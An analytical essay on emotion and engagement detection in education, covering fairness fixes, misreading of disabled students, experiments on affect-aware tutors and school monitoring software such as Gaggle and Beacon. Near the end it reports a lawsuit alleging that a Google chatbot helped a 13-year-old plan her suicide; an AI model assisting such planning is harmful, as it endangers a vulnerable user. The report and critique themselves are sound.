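Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model*, tried to make predictions more similar for men and women. In DAiSEE, the dataset of webcam clips, the most common engagement label was "high" for men and "very high" for women. An ordinary model learned the difference and rated 43% of women's clips "very high" but only 23% of men's.

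Their remedy, attribute-orthogonal regularisation, gives the model two branches that share the same facial features. One branch predicts gender and the other engagement. Each has a set of weights for the features, and training penalises the engagement branch when its weights overlap with those of the gender branch:

overlap = |w₁ · w₂| / (‖w₁‖ × ‖w₂‖)

training penalty = engagement error + λ × overlap

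If the weights for two features are (3, 4) in one branch and (4, 3) in the other, the overlap is 24/25, or 0.96. With (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0, so the two sets of weights are orthogonal (at right angles). The number λ sets how much the overlap matters. Thiering and colleagues trained the gender branch first, using about 38,000 photographs from outside DAiSEE, because a version trained on DAiSEE was right only about 60% of the time. They then froze that branch and trained the one for engagement.

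The method doesn't guarantee that gender has no influence. Features are often correlated, so the outputs of two branches can be related even when their weights are at right angles.

The predictions for men and women did become more similar. Thiering and colleagues correlated the predicted shares of men and women at each of the four levels, and the correlation rose from 0.897 to 0.999. But the correlation was already high for the original model, even though that model rated women "very high" nearly twice as often as men. It was high partly because the model never predicted the two lowest levels for anyone.

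The gap between men and women in F1 score for "very high" clips shrank mainly because the model got worse at matching the women's labels. The score fell from 0.50 to 0.37 for women and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for men. With further training, overall accuracy fell from 54.5% to 48%, about what the model would have scored by answering "high" every time. Before the change, the model correctly identified no disengaged clips of men or women. Afterwards, its F1 score for "low" clips was only 0.09 for men and 0.03 for women.

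The lower score for women may not mean that the new model is less accurate for them, because the score depends on the raters' labels. If the raters overestimated women's engagement, the model may be more accurate than its score suggests. If the women really were more engaged, the method removed a true difference. Thiering and colleagues recognise that the data may not show which is true, but conclude that an ideal classifier would always predict the same distribution for both groups. That doesn't follow, because it assumes that the groups are equally engaged.

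Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, set out to reduce unequal errors. They used a dataset in which experts had rated the attention of 57 students from 1 to 5. Their transformer, a kind of neural network, estimates attention from ten seconds of facial images, then adjusts the estimate slightly using heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch.

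During training, they calculated each student's average error, averaged those errors within each group, and penalised the gap between the best and worst groups:

training penalty = attention error + λ × (worst group's error − best group's error)

The table shows the average gap in error, in points on the attention scale. For example, if the average error were 0.32 for men and 0.28 for women, the gap would be 0.04. The researchers chose λ using nine students, then tested the model on nine others, repeating the training ten times.

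| | Students used to choose λ | New students |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, ordinary model | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Gender gap, with penalty | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Age gap, ordinary model | 0.105 | 0.126 |
| Age gap, with penalty | 0.093 | 0.150 |

The penalty narrowed the gender and age gaps for the students used to tune it but widened both for new students. When Fragkiadakis and colleagues divided the students in ten other ways, the penalty reduced the gender gap for new students in three of the ten divisions and the age gap in two. The groups were again very small. The original test set had only three men and one person over 26, so one unusual student could change the result.

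A model can also have similar errors across groups because it predicts poorly for everyone. The version that used only smartwatch data had the smallest gap in error between age groups, but its average error of 0.313 was no better than the 0.312 from always guessing the average rating. The full model's error was 0.283, a modest improvement. For this reason, Fragkiadakis and colleagues also report the error for the group with the least accurate predictions, which stays high when a model predicts poorly for everyone.

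The study does not cover race because the software that guessed the students' gender, age and ethnicity from their faces classified about 95% of them as white.

Developers can also give more weight to examples from under-represented groups before training, or set a different alarm threshold for each group afterwards. Separate thresholds can equalise recall without retraining the model, but they require data on each student's group, which may mean collecting sensitive information that the school would not otherwise have shared.

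### Disabled and neurodivergent students

Many detectors rely on the assumption that an attentive student faces the screen, sits fairly still and makes familiar facial expressions. This assumption is wrong for many disabled students, for different reasons.

Autistic students may avoid eye contact or look away to concentrate, and some make facial expressions that other people find hard to interpret. Rocking or repeated hand movements may help a student stay calm, but a posture model could classify them as restlessness. Students with ADHD often fidget and look around more than their classmates. Movement may help some of them concentrate, so a detector could report disengagement while they are paying attention. Stimulant medication can raise the heart rate and widen the pupils, which would affect estimates of stress and mental load.

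Bell's palsy usually weakens one side of the face temporarily, and Möbius syndrome, present from birth, can prevent most facial movement and limit sideways eye movement. Software that treats a still face as boredom could label a student with facial paralysis bored in every lesson. Tics can cause the opposite error, because they add rapid blinking, grimacing and head jerks that have nothing to do with the work.

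A student with a visual impairment may hold her face close to the screen, turn her head to use the part of her vision that works best, or have involuntary eye movements that an eye tracker can't follow. A blind student using a screen reader has no reason to face the screen. Log-based detectors can also misread students with disabilities, because listening to a page or typing with a motor impairment takes longer, and the log doesn't record the reason for a pause.

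Clinicians know these effects on the body well, but claims about how they affect educational detectors still rest mostly on argument. Ashwin and Biswas, Thiering and colleagues, Fragkiadakis and colleagues, and Nasiar and colleagues give no separate scores for disabled students. The nearest work that Nasiar and colleagues cite, by Lee and colleagues in 2025, examines ADHD-related bias in predicting academic performance rather than in detecting feelings. There are good reasons to expect detectors to misjudge autistic students, but this evidence doesn't show how often a given system does so.

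Ordinary test sets are unlikely to reveal whether detectors fail for students with uncommon disabilities. The standard DAiSEE test set contains 21 students. If a condition affects one student in 100, a random group of that size has about an 81% chance of including nobody with it. Adding a few disabled students would not be enough, because two autistic students may differ from each other as much as from their classmates. Observers who don't know a student may also mislabel her, so researchers would need her own account, in speech or however else she communicates.

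### Adjusting the detector to each student

Personal calibration compares students with themselves instead of with an average. The simplest version records a student's usual readings and measures each new one against them:

adjusted reading = (new reading − student's average) / student's usual variation

Suppose two students both have a heart rate of 88 beats per minute. The first averages 70 and usually varies by about 6, so her adjusted reading is 3 (18 above her average, divided by 6), which is very unusual for her. The second averages 85 with the same variation, so his adjusted reading is 0.5. A system that used only the raw heart rate would treat them alike. Adjusting for each student's baseline could also stop software from classifying a student's naturally low brow as a frown.

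Calibration of this kind needs no labels, but it can't correct for a signal that means something different for a particular student. If a student looks away when she is thinking hard, the software can use her average to judge how unusual a long look away is, but it can't tell from this that she is concentrating. Calibration can also hide a persistent problem. If a student is anxious in every maths lesson, her baseline will include that anxiety, and the software will treat it as normal.

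Developers need a student's own reports of how she feels to learn what the signals mean for her. If she is frustrated in 5% of moments, collecting 20 examples of frustration takes about 400 reports, or roughly 67 hours of lessons at one report every ten minutes. Developers can reduce the number by starting with a general model and adjusting it, but rare states will still need many reports. By then the school will have a detailed record of how she feels, which is much of what it wanted from the detector.

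The baseline may also go out of date. Physiological readings can differ more between days than between emotions on the same day, so a stress model fitted on Monday may be wrong by Thursday. The face-based detectors for the physics game generalised across days, but those days were close together, and a new medication or pair of glasses could still require recalibration.

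## Do tutors that respond to emotion teach better?

In small experiments, some tutors that respond to emotion have taught some students better. Two experiments compared help triggered by a detector with the same kind of help given at fixed or random times, and neither found that the detector improved learning. This result matters to schools considering monitoring, because a tutor can give encouragement on a timer without estimating how students feel.

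### What a tutor can do about a feeling

A tutor that detects boredom or frustration can encourage the student, change the difficulty, give a hint, suggest a break or notify the teacher. Ben Chaabene and colleagues built a chatbot that gives hints when a student seems not to understand, goal reminders when motivation seems low, and suggestions of a break or mindfulness when stress seems high. It also alerts the instructor to students it classifies as at risk.

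Each response does some harm when the detector is wrong. An unnecessary hint spoils a problem the student was about to solve, and an easier exercise wastes the time of a student who was only thinking. Encouragement can also go wrong, although it looks like the safest choice, which may be why so many experiments use it. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of these responses by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a study in which students who were weak at maths heard how relevant the subject was to their lives and ended up valuing it less, apparently because they found the message threatening.

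Tutors may sometimes teach better by leaving learners confused, or even by confusing them. In two experiments in the same review, with 63 and 76 learners, animated characters contradicted each other about a flawed research study. The contradictions made no difference to learners who weren't confused by them, but those who were confused did substantially better on later tests. But researchers can't assign people to be confused, and the learners who noticed the contradictions may have done better because they were paying more attention.

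A tutor can also help with students' feelings without detecting them. In another experiment, 93 people studied the US Constitution for 45 minutes. At the start, the researchers asked everyone in one group, regardless of how they felt, to treat the document as a test for a copy-editing job with a law firm and check it for errors. This group learned more, and reported less confusion and frustration, than people who only looked for errors or who had no special instructions.

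### Why a timer is the right comparison

As with Jie and Li's system for online classes, an affect-aware tutor may teach better than an ordinary one because of its messages rather than its detector. Many responses also include extra teaching, which could help students regardless of how they feel. An experiment that only compares the two tutors can't separate the effects of the detector, the messages and the extra teaching.

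To test the detector itself, researchers have to keep the messages the same and change only what triggers them. In an invented example, students improve by 10 points with no messages, 14 with messages on a fixed schedule, and 15 with messages triggered by a detector. The encouragement then adds 4 points and the detector only 1 more, so a school could get most of the benefit without a detector.

A fixed schedule is a poor control if all students get frustrated at the same point, because a timer set to that point will do as well as a good detector. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending messages at random times, or by sending each student messages at the times when another student triggered the detector.

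### Affective AutoTutor

*A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) reports one of the best-known experiments. The tutor, Affective AutoTutor, chooses its reply using the student's current and previous emotional states, its confidence in its estimate of the current state, the student's general ability and the quality of the latest answer. Its messages attribute bad feelings to the material or the tutor, never to the student. A bored student might read that the topic can be dull and that the tutor will help them get through it. The hints and questions are the same as in the ordinary AutoTutor, so the experiment tested emotional support rather than a different way of teaching.

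The detector chose between boredom, confusion, frustration and no strong feeling, and was right about half the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to one of the two tutors for two 30-minute sessions on different topics in computer literacy. They measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

learning gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

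A student who went from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5.

In the second session, but not the first, students who knew little beforehand learned more with the affective tutor than with the ordinary one, by 0.713 standard deviations. A difference that size would put the average student with the affective tutor ahead of about 76% of comparable students with the ordinary one. These low-knowledge students also did better on related topics that the tutor hadn't covered. Students who already knew more never benefited, and in the first session they learned less with the affective tutor.

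D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser conclude that a tutor should not offer support until students need it. Their explanation is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the results. Dividing the 84 people by tutor and prior knowledge leaves about 21 in each group, and by a rough calculation the true benefit in the second session could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 standard deviations. The experiment also had no group that received the same supportive messages at other times. Because the detector was wrong half the time, many of the messages must have been badly matched to the student's state, so the benefit may have come from a friendlier tutor.

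### Messages for frustrated cadets

DeFalco and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the message from the effect of the detector. After building their detectors for the combat-medic game, they ran two more experiments at West Point. In the first, in 2015, cadets played five scenarios, two of which ended in the patient's death whatever they did. The researchers ordered the scenarios to raise the cadets' hopes and then frustrate them.

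Each cadet received one of four kinds of message, or none. The game showed a message when the log-based detector put the probability of frustration above 0.5, at most once per scenario. One kind addressed confidence, or "self-efficacy", by telling cadets that difficult did not mean impossible. A second gave facts about why treatment mattered, such as survival rates with tourniquets, and a third appealed to the cadets' identity as soldiers, for example by quoting General Patton. The fourth, given to one control group, consisted of neutral facts, such as the origin of the combat medic in the American Civil War.

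The researchers analysed results from 124 of the 141 cadets, after losing some test scores to technical failures. The table shows the average improvement on a 20-question test.

| Message | Cadets | Average gain, in questions | Average detections of frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 24 | 1.17 | 6.33 |
| Value of treatment | 26 | 0.61 | 6.19 |
| Identity as a soldier | 26 | 0.35 | 6.65 |
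| Neutral facts (control) | 25 | 0.68 | 6.28 |
| None (control) | 23 | 0.43 | 6.70 |

Only the confidence messages did significantly better than both controls. The neutral factual messages had the same trigger, so comparing them with the confidence messages suggests that the wording mattered, but can't show whether the timing did. The other two kinds of motivational message did no better than the neutral ones, so encouragement in general was not enough.

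The gain was small, about half a question more than with neutral facts. The statistical tests seem to have adjusted for how often the software detected frustration during play, which is risky because the messages might change that number. But the software detected frustration about as often with the confidence messages as with the neutral ones. If the confidence messages helped, they may have done so by making cadets try harder rather than by reducing their frustration.

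The 2016 experiment was meant to test the detectors. All three groups were supposed to receive the confidence messages, triggered in one group by the log-based detector, in another by the posture detector and in the third by a fixed schedule. The schedule used the average times at which the log-based detector had triggered messages in the previous experiment.

The posture detector never triggered a message, so the 31 cadets assigned to it became a group that received none. DeFalco and colleagues think the cameras were probably set up slightly differently from those used to collect the training data. The detector had worked in a pilot, but the researchers couldn't easily make it more sensitive because they found it hard to tell which movements would trigger it.

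The log-based detector, by contrast, triggered a message for every cadet in the second and third scenarios, at about the same times as the schedule did. Yet observers saw no frustration in about 38% of the cadets in that group. The observers may have missed some brief episodes, but the detector did little to identify who needed help.

Learning did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .588). If neither the messages nor their timing had any effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 59% of such experiments. Observers also found no significant difference in frustration.

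This was a weak test of the detector, because the schedule had nearly the same timing. It gave stronger evidence against the messages, since cadets who received none learned about as much as the others. DeFalco and colleagues accept that their earlier result may have failed to replicate. They also suggest that the cadets were less frustrated this time, or received too few messages, because they played three scenarios instead of five. Either is possible, and they propose comparing the long and short versions directly.

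### A physics tutor that listens for doubt

ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, offers a better test of timing. It uses the sound and wording of each answer to estimate whether the student is uncertain. When the student is right but seems unsure, it adds questions or an explanation. In a 2011 experiment that D'Mello and colleagues describe, 72 learners were split into groups that received this extra teaching after answers that seemed uncertain, after randomly chosen answers, or not at all. The learners whose tutor responded to uncertainty did slightly better than both other groups, but the differences were not statistically significant. The software often failed to detect uncertainty, so it had fewer chances to respond.

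The same team then added a response to disengagement. Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014), in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts*, tested it on 67 college students who each worked through five physics problems. If a student seemed disengaged but answered correctly, the tutor showed a progress chart and a short tip. If the answer was wrong, the tutor gave a tip and an easier fill-in-the-blank question before explaining the point. A third version also responded to uncertainty.

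The table gives the average learning gain, calculated with the same formula as for AutoTutor, and the number of students in each group.

| Version of ITSPOKE | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored both states | 46.6% (22) | 38.7% (11) | 54.6% (11) |
| Responded to disengagement | 51.4% (22) | 62.2% (10) | 40.6% (12) |
| Responded to both | 53.2% (23) | 58.8% (7) | 47.5% (16) |

Across all students, the differences were well within what chance would produce (p = .62). The overall averages exaggerate them slightly by giving men and women equal weight, although there were more women. If every student counts equally, the three figures are about 47%, 50% and 51%.

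When the tutor responded to disengagement, men learned significantly more and women learned less, though the difference for women was not significant. Litman and Forbes-Riley suggest that men and women may need different responses. In an earlier experiment by the same team, in which a hidden person listened to students on the tutor's behalf, responding to uncertainty helped only women. Each group of men or women had seven to 16 students, so I would want to see the pattern repeated before designing a tutor around it.

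### Learning companions

Some tutors give encouragement through an animated character who works alongside the student. Woolf, Arroyo and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of motivational learning companions on low achieving students*, ran a randomised trial in two American public high schools. About 100 students used a maths tutor, either with a companion or, in the control group, without one. At the start, low-achieving students, a third of whom had learning disabilities, were more frustrated by maths, more anxious about it and less excited by it than other students. After working with a companion, they reported less frustration and anxiety.

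Feeling less anxious benefits students even if their marks stay the same. But these reports of feelings don't show that students learned more, and a comparison with a control group that had no companion can't show whether the companion's responses had to match what a student felt to have this effect.

An experiment with 61 children aged 11 to 13 came closer to testing that. The children tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. Some worked with a character that copied their expressions and posture after a four-second delay, using data from a camera, a chair, a skin sensor and a pressure-sensitive mouse. Others worked with one whose movements were prerecorded. The character also gave either advice on the task or encouragement, such as telling the children that effort strengthens the mind like a muscle.

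Across all the children, neither the copying nor the encouragement significantly affected persistence, frustration or motivation. Girls given both the copying and the encouragement reported less frustration than girls given only one, but each group contained only seven or eight children.

DeFalco and colleagues describe research on a tutor that detected students gaming the system. Messages about effort and strategy reduced gaming and frustration and increased interest, but did not improve learning. In a separate experiment with 80 learners, students preferred a version of an algebra tutor that sent motivational messages, but learned no more from it.

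### Tutors built on large language models

Older tutors could only choose from lines their developers had written. A large language model can write a sympathetic reply to almost anything, so emotion-aware tutors are now easy to build. Testing whether they teach better still takes as long as it did before, and many researchers rate the tutors' replies instead.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Seventy-seven assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured a later result, such as learning or success on a task. Only 20 tutors explicitly estimated the student's state, usually what the student knew rather than felt. Nine studies combined an estimate of the student's state, a response based on it, a defined teaching strategy and a measured result.

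*MathBuddy* combines estimates of emotion from the student's text and face, then prompts the language model to use a matching teaching strategy. Adding emotion raised its win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred its replies, by 23 points. A separate measure of teaching quality rose by 3 points. A higher win rate doesn't establish that the tutor teaches better, because a judge may prefer a reply that sounds kind even if it doesn't clear up the student's mistake.

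*Micro-level AI Feedback Features* (2026) examined consecutive messages between students and an AI tutor. When a student was confused, encouragement and acknowledgement of difficulty had no detectable association with whether the student's next message showed more understanding or further confusion. The tutor may have been most sympathetic towards the most confused students, which would hide a real benefit. Sympathy could also matter more for whether students come back the following week than for their next message.

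In a longer study by Ben Chaabene and colleagues, 45 programming students used a chatbot for eight weeks. They reported less stress and more motivation, and their academic results improved moderately. The study had no control group, and the researchers acknowledge that the chatbot's novelty, the passage of time or the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average could explain the changes.

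Zhang and colleagues labelled students' messages to the programming tutor PyTutor and found that neutral moments came before an improvement in mood more often than before a decline. They suggest that tutors could step in when a student seems neutral, but they didn't test this. If students tend to cheer up after neutral moments anyway, stepping in then may add little.

In a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors, rather than the software, responded to students' emotions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model, with a human tutor who supervised each conversation and could edit the model's messages. The most common reason for editing, given for 44.3% of edits, was to change the pace to avoid exasperating the student. One tutor said that students "quite often" got frustrated and lost all interest in the question.

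Students helped by the supervised model answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who saw only a fixed hint. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap. The trial did not compare edited with unedited messages, so it can't show how much the change of pace contributed. It does suggest that the AI tutor itself caused some of the frustration. If so, developers might do better to make it ask fewer questions than to add a frustration detector.

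There is better evidence for adapting the difficulty, at least when the tutor adapts to students' work and not their feelings. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in high schools in which a program used students' interactions with an AI tutor to choose practice problems of suitable difficulty. These students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence of problems. Most research on tutors that respond to emotion lacks this kind of control group.

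Recent meta-analyses combine many kinds of AI tutor, so their averages do not isolate the effect of responding to emotion. *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?* found an average benefit of 0.255 standard deviations across 37 studies, but only 0.067 in trials shorter than a week. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) found an average benefit of 0.401 across 27 studies of agents based on generative AI. Fernández-Herrero's scoping review (2024), *Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, more directly covers tutors that respond to emotion. It includes 30 studies of 27 systems but does not pool their results into one estimate.

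### What would detection add to a good AI tutor?

The need for a detector is less obvious if AI tutors already teach as well as people without estimating students' feelings. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest experiment discussed here, with 2,383 adults and questions modelled on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Participants took a test, spent an hour either with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a matching test.

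Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The researchers had decided to treat any difference within about 4 points as equivalent, and by that standard the two kinds of tutoring were equivalent (p = .015). They could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

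The AI tutors were language models with no affect detector. They communicated by text and were instructed to be "encouraging" and to treat mistakes as normal and fixable. They had the student's answers and response times from the first test, and the conversation so far. They could respond if a student typed that she was lost, but they had no data from her face or voice. The human tutors taught by live video call and could notice a sigh or a puzzled look.

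The experiment doesn't show that noticing those signs is worth little. Reading their students' moods may have helped the human tutors teach, but something else they did, such as setting fewer practice problems, may have offset the benefit. Nobody measured how they responded to emotion. There were also only nine human tutors for each half of the test, teaching 140 sessions between them, compared with 2,139 AI sessions.

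The participants also differed from the students affect detection is supposed to help. They were adults, with a median age of 21, who received $50 for completing a single session. Northcutt and colleagues excluded 186 sessions because the student participated too little in the AI tutoring. That is reasonable for measuring what tutoring can do for people who use it, but some of those students were probably bored or had given up. Any benefit from a tutor that re-engaged them would not appear in these results.

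To test what detection adds, researchers could give the same AI tutor to three groups of students. The tutor would receive the detector's estimates for each student in the first group, estimates taken from other students in the second, and no estimates in the third. If the first two groups learned equally well, the estimates would be doing no more than prompting the tutor to be kind.

### Who benefits, and who gets annoyed

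D'Mello and colleagues found that the effect of a tutor's responses to emotion almost always depended on the student or the lesson. The most plausible pattern is that emotional support helps struggling students and hinders others. The results for Affective AutoTutor and for low-achieving students in the trial by Woolf and colleagues fit this pattern.

Among cadets who received messages about the value of treatment, those who scored low on a questionnaire about grit, or persistence, improved by 2.5 questions, while the grittier ones got slightly worse. DeFalco and colleagues suggest that persistent cadets may have found the messages unnecessary or annoying. But the low-grit group had only eight cadets, and they had started with lower scores, so some improvement was likely anyway. The decline among the others was small enough to be due to chance.

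GazeTutor, a biology tutor with an eye tracker, produced the opposite pattern, with students of high academic aptitude gaining the most and those of low aptitude doing somewhat worse. When students looked away from the important parts of the screen, it told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. The 48 students in the experiment used versions with and without this feature, and overall they did better with it on questions requiring deep reasoning. Repeating an explanation may help only students who can follow it, and a discouraged student may first need a reason to continue.

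Different responses could therefore suit different students, as D'Mello and colleagues argue. But researchers who find no overall effect and then compare men with women, or gritty students with less gritty ones, will sometimes find a difference by chance. With five independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability of at least one significant result is about 23%. The groups that seem to benefit also change from one experiment to the next, as would be expected if the differences were due to chance.

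Larger experiments could tell these explanations apart. If responding to emotion improved learning by 0.255 standard deviations, as much as the average AI agent does in total, researchers would need about 240 students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 21 in each group, as in the comparison of low-knowledge students using AutoTutor, they would have that chance only if the benefit were nearly 0.9 standard deviations. All the experiments on emotional support described here had fewer than 150 participants in total.

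## Do automated alerts about students in distress help or harm?

Distress alerts have probably helped some students and have clearly harmed others, and nobody has yet shown which effect is larger. Unlike the tutoring software in the previous section, monitoring software reports its estimate of a student's feelings to an adult, who may call the student out of class, phone a parent or send a police officer to the house.

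### From a search to a phone call

American schools that accept federal money for internet access must block obscene and harmful websites. Monitoring software goes further by linking worrying searches and writing to a student's name. Widely used products include Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Lightspeed Alert, Securly and Bark. Gaggle covers about 6 million students in some 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press (Bryan and Lurye, 2025).

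Suppose a student writes in a Google document at 11 p.m. that she wants to die. If her school uses Gaggle, an algorithm scans the text and sends a screenshot to a reviewer at the company. If the reviewer thinks it may be serious, the company alerts the school, and if the danger seems imminent, it phones school officials. If nobody answers, Gaggle may in rare cases ask the police to check on her. The scanning covers her school account on any device, including a family computer.

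GoGuardian Beacon sorts alerts into categories, and the most urgent is "active planning" of suicide. According to GoGuardian, the software also scans Gmail, Outlook and popular AI chat sites, and schools decide who receives each kind of alert at each time of day. In The Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety*, a school employee describes getting an email for most alerts and a phone call for very high-risk ones. Outside school hours, the call goes to someone else in the county, who is a police officer in some districts.

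O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of all 14 companies they could find that sell such monitoring to American schools. Twelve monitor students around the clock, wherever they are. Ten say they use AI to flag activity, and the other four automate the flagging without explaining how. Six report that people review the alerts, and four give each student a "wellness" or "risk" score. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, offer crisis responses by their own staff, which can include contacting the police. Only Gaggle offers students virtual crisis support.

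These figures describe what companies advertised in early 2024, and the count of six is probably too low. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle as having no human reviewers, but Bryan and Lurye describe the work of Gaggle's reviewers, and GoGuardian's comparison chart lists both Gaggle and Securly as having human review.

### Claims of lives saved

Gaggle said its customers had saved the lives of 722 students in the 2018–19 school year, according to THE Journal's *Online Student Monitoring Platform Prevents Suicides* (2019). In a press release, GoGuardian (2025) estimates that Beacon has "prevented" 18,623 students from physical harm. According to a footnote, this is the number of students Beacon's alerts flagged as at risk between March 2020 and July 2024. GoGuardian's claim is true only if every alert was correct, every student would otherwise have come to harm, and every school's response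 worked.

Outsiders can't check such claims, because companies don't publish their false-alert rates and nobody knows what would have happened without the software. A Texas official quoted in The Texas Tribune's *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (2022) said that monitoring had prevented harm between students. But he said of the size of the threat, "We don't know but the fact that we don't know is a good thing."

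Some individual cases are much more persuasive. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes Tracy Clements, a counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, who thought monitoring software was a waste of her time. Within weeks of the district's trial, an alert told her that a student had searched for information about a fatal overdose. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house and found signs that the student was preparing to overdose. She later said that the software identified students who hid their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google". In Highline, near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle deliberately, writing messages that they knew a staff member would read.

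*Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student's Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) covers a more recent case, in which the family of a 13-year-old girl is suing Google and alleges that its chatbot helped her plan her suicide. *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the complaint, which says that the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral" 32 days after she started it, and that staff and parents then stepped in. No court has ruled on these allegations, but if they are true, the alert came late and may still have saved her life.

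RAND, a research organisation, interviewed dozens of people for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024, first published in 2023). School staff said the software had identified at-risk students whom their other programmes would have missed. K-12 Dive reports that parents, advocates and some staff also worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy. RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Interviews like these show that the software sometimes finds a student in danger, but not how often it does so or whether the student ends up safer.

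### One study of suicide rates

The only outcome study of a school product here is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint. It compared youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 without it, from 2018 to 2022. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison counties from the change in the Beacon counties:

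effect = (later rate − earlier rate, with Beacon) − (later rate − earlier rate, without Beacon)

The two sets of counties had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for demographics and region. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* warns that the study's design limits conclusions about cause. GoGuardian's press release cites the result as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

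I doubt that the software caused the whole difference. County figures include young people in schools without Beacon. If half of a county's young people were in schools that used it, suicides among them would have to fall by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. Districts that buy such software may also be more likely to hire counsellors or train teachers, and the pandemic affected counties in different ways. The method accounts for differences that stay constant over time, but not for a counselling programme that started at the same time as the monitoring.

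Neosho's school district is a small example of this difficulty. It averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon, then had none for four years. If deaths occurred independently at the old rate, the chance of that would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck is a poor explanation. But suicides can cluster, which makes a period with none less surprising after a period with many, and GoGuardian had good reason to publicise this district rather than one with worse results. Clements had also set up a communitywide mental health task force before Beacon was introduced, and she doesn't give the software full credit.

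### How many alerts are false?

In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed records that the Associated Press obtained from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. District officials had judged almost two-thirds of the alerts from Gaggle's software to be non-issues. More than 200 false alarms came from homework. The software also flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity, and one student says it flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

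The table compares Lawrence with four other districts. The Polk County figures come from what officers said at public meetings, and the other figures come from records, district officials or press reports.

| District and software | Period | Alerts | Further detail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas (Gaggle) | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds non-issues | Lurye |
| Vancouver, Washington (Gaggle) | October 2023 to October 2024 | Total not given | Nearly 2,200 students flagged, about 10% of enrolment | Bryan and Lurye |
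| Owasso, Oklahoma (Gaggle) | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment | Bryan and Lurye |
| Polk County, Florida (Gaggle) | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations | Lurye |
| New Franklin, Missouri (Bark, free version) | Since 2022 | Hundreds of thousands | About 400 students | The Pitch |

Polk County, with more than 100,000 students, had roughly one alert a year for every 800 students. New Franklin has had at least 500 alerts per student. No difference in students' mental health could explain that gap, so the districts must be counting very different things. Polk's safety programme may have received only the most serious cases, while the free version of Bark seems to flag almost anything. A vendor's total number of alerts is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also explains what triggers an alert.

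Lawrence's records suggest that at least a third of alerts concerned a real issue, which is better than the 14% precision in the earlier hypothetical crisis example. But a real issue could range from a student planning suicide to a student being rude to a classmate. School officials decided which issues were real, with no clinical check. None of these records include students who were in danger but triggered no alert.

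### Police, outing and discipline

In August 2023 police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a message she sent to friends on her school account. Her friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, and she had replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which the school's monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had misused the product and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the school had little discretion.

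Police also respond to alerts about suicide. In Neosho, an officer goes to a student's home about three times a year, generally between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., according to a press report quoted in Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*. The same report describes a girl who had such a visit after a false alarm. Her mother said it was "one of the worst experiences" of the girl's life. Software adds the most to what teachers can do at night, when no teacher is watching, but a police officer may then be the only person available to respond.

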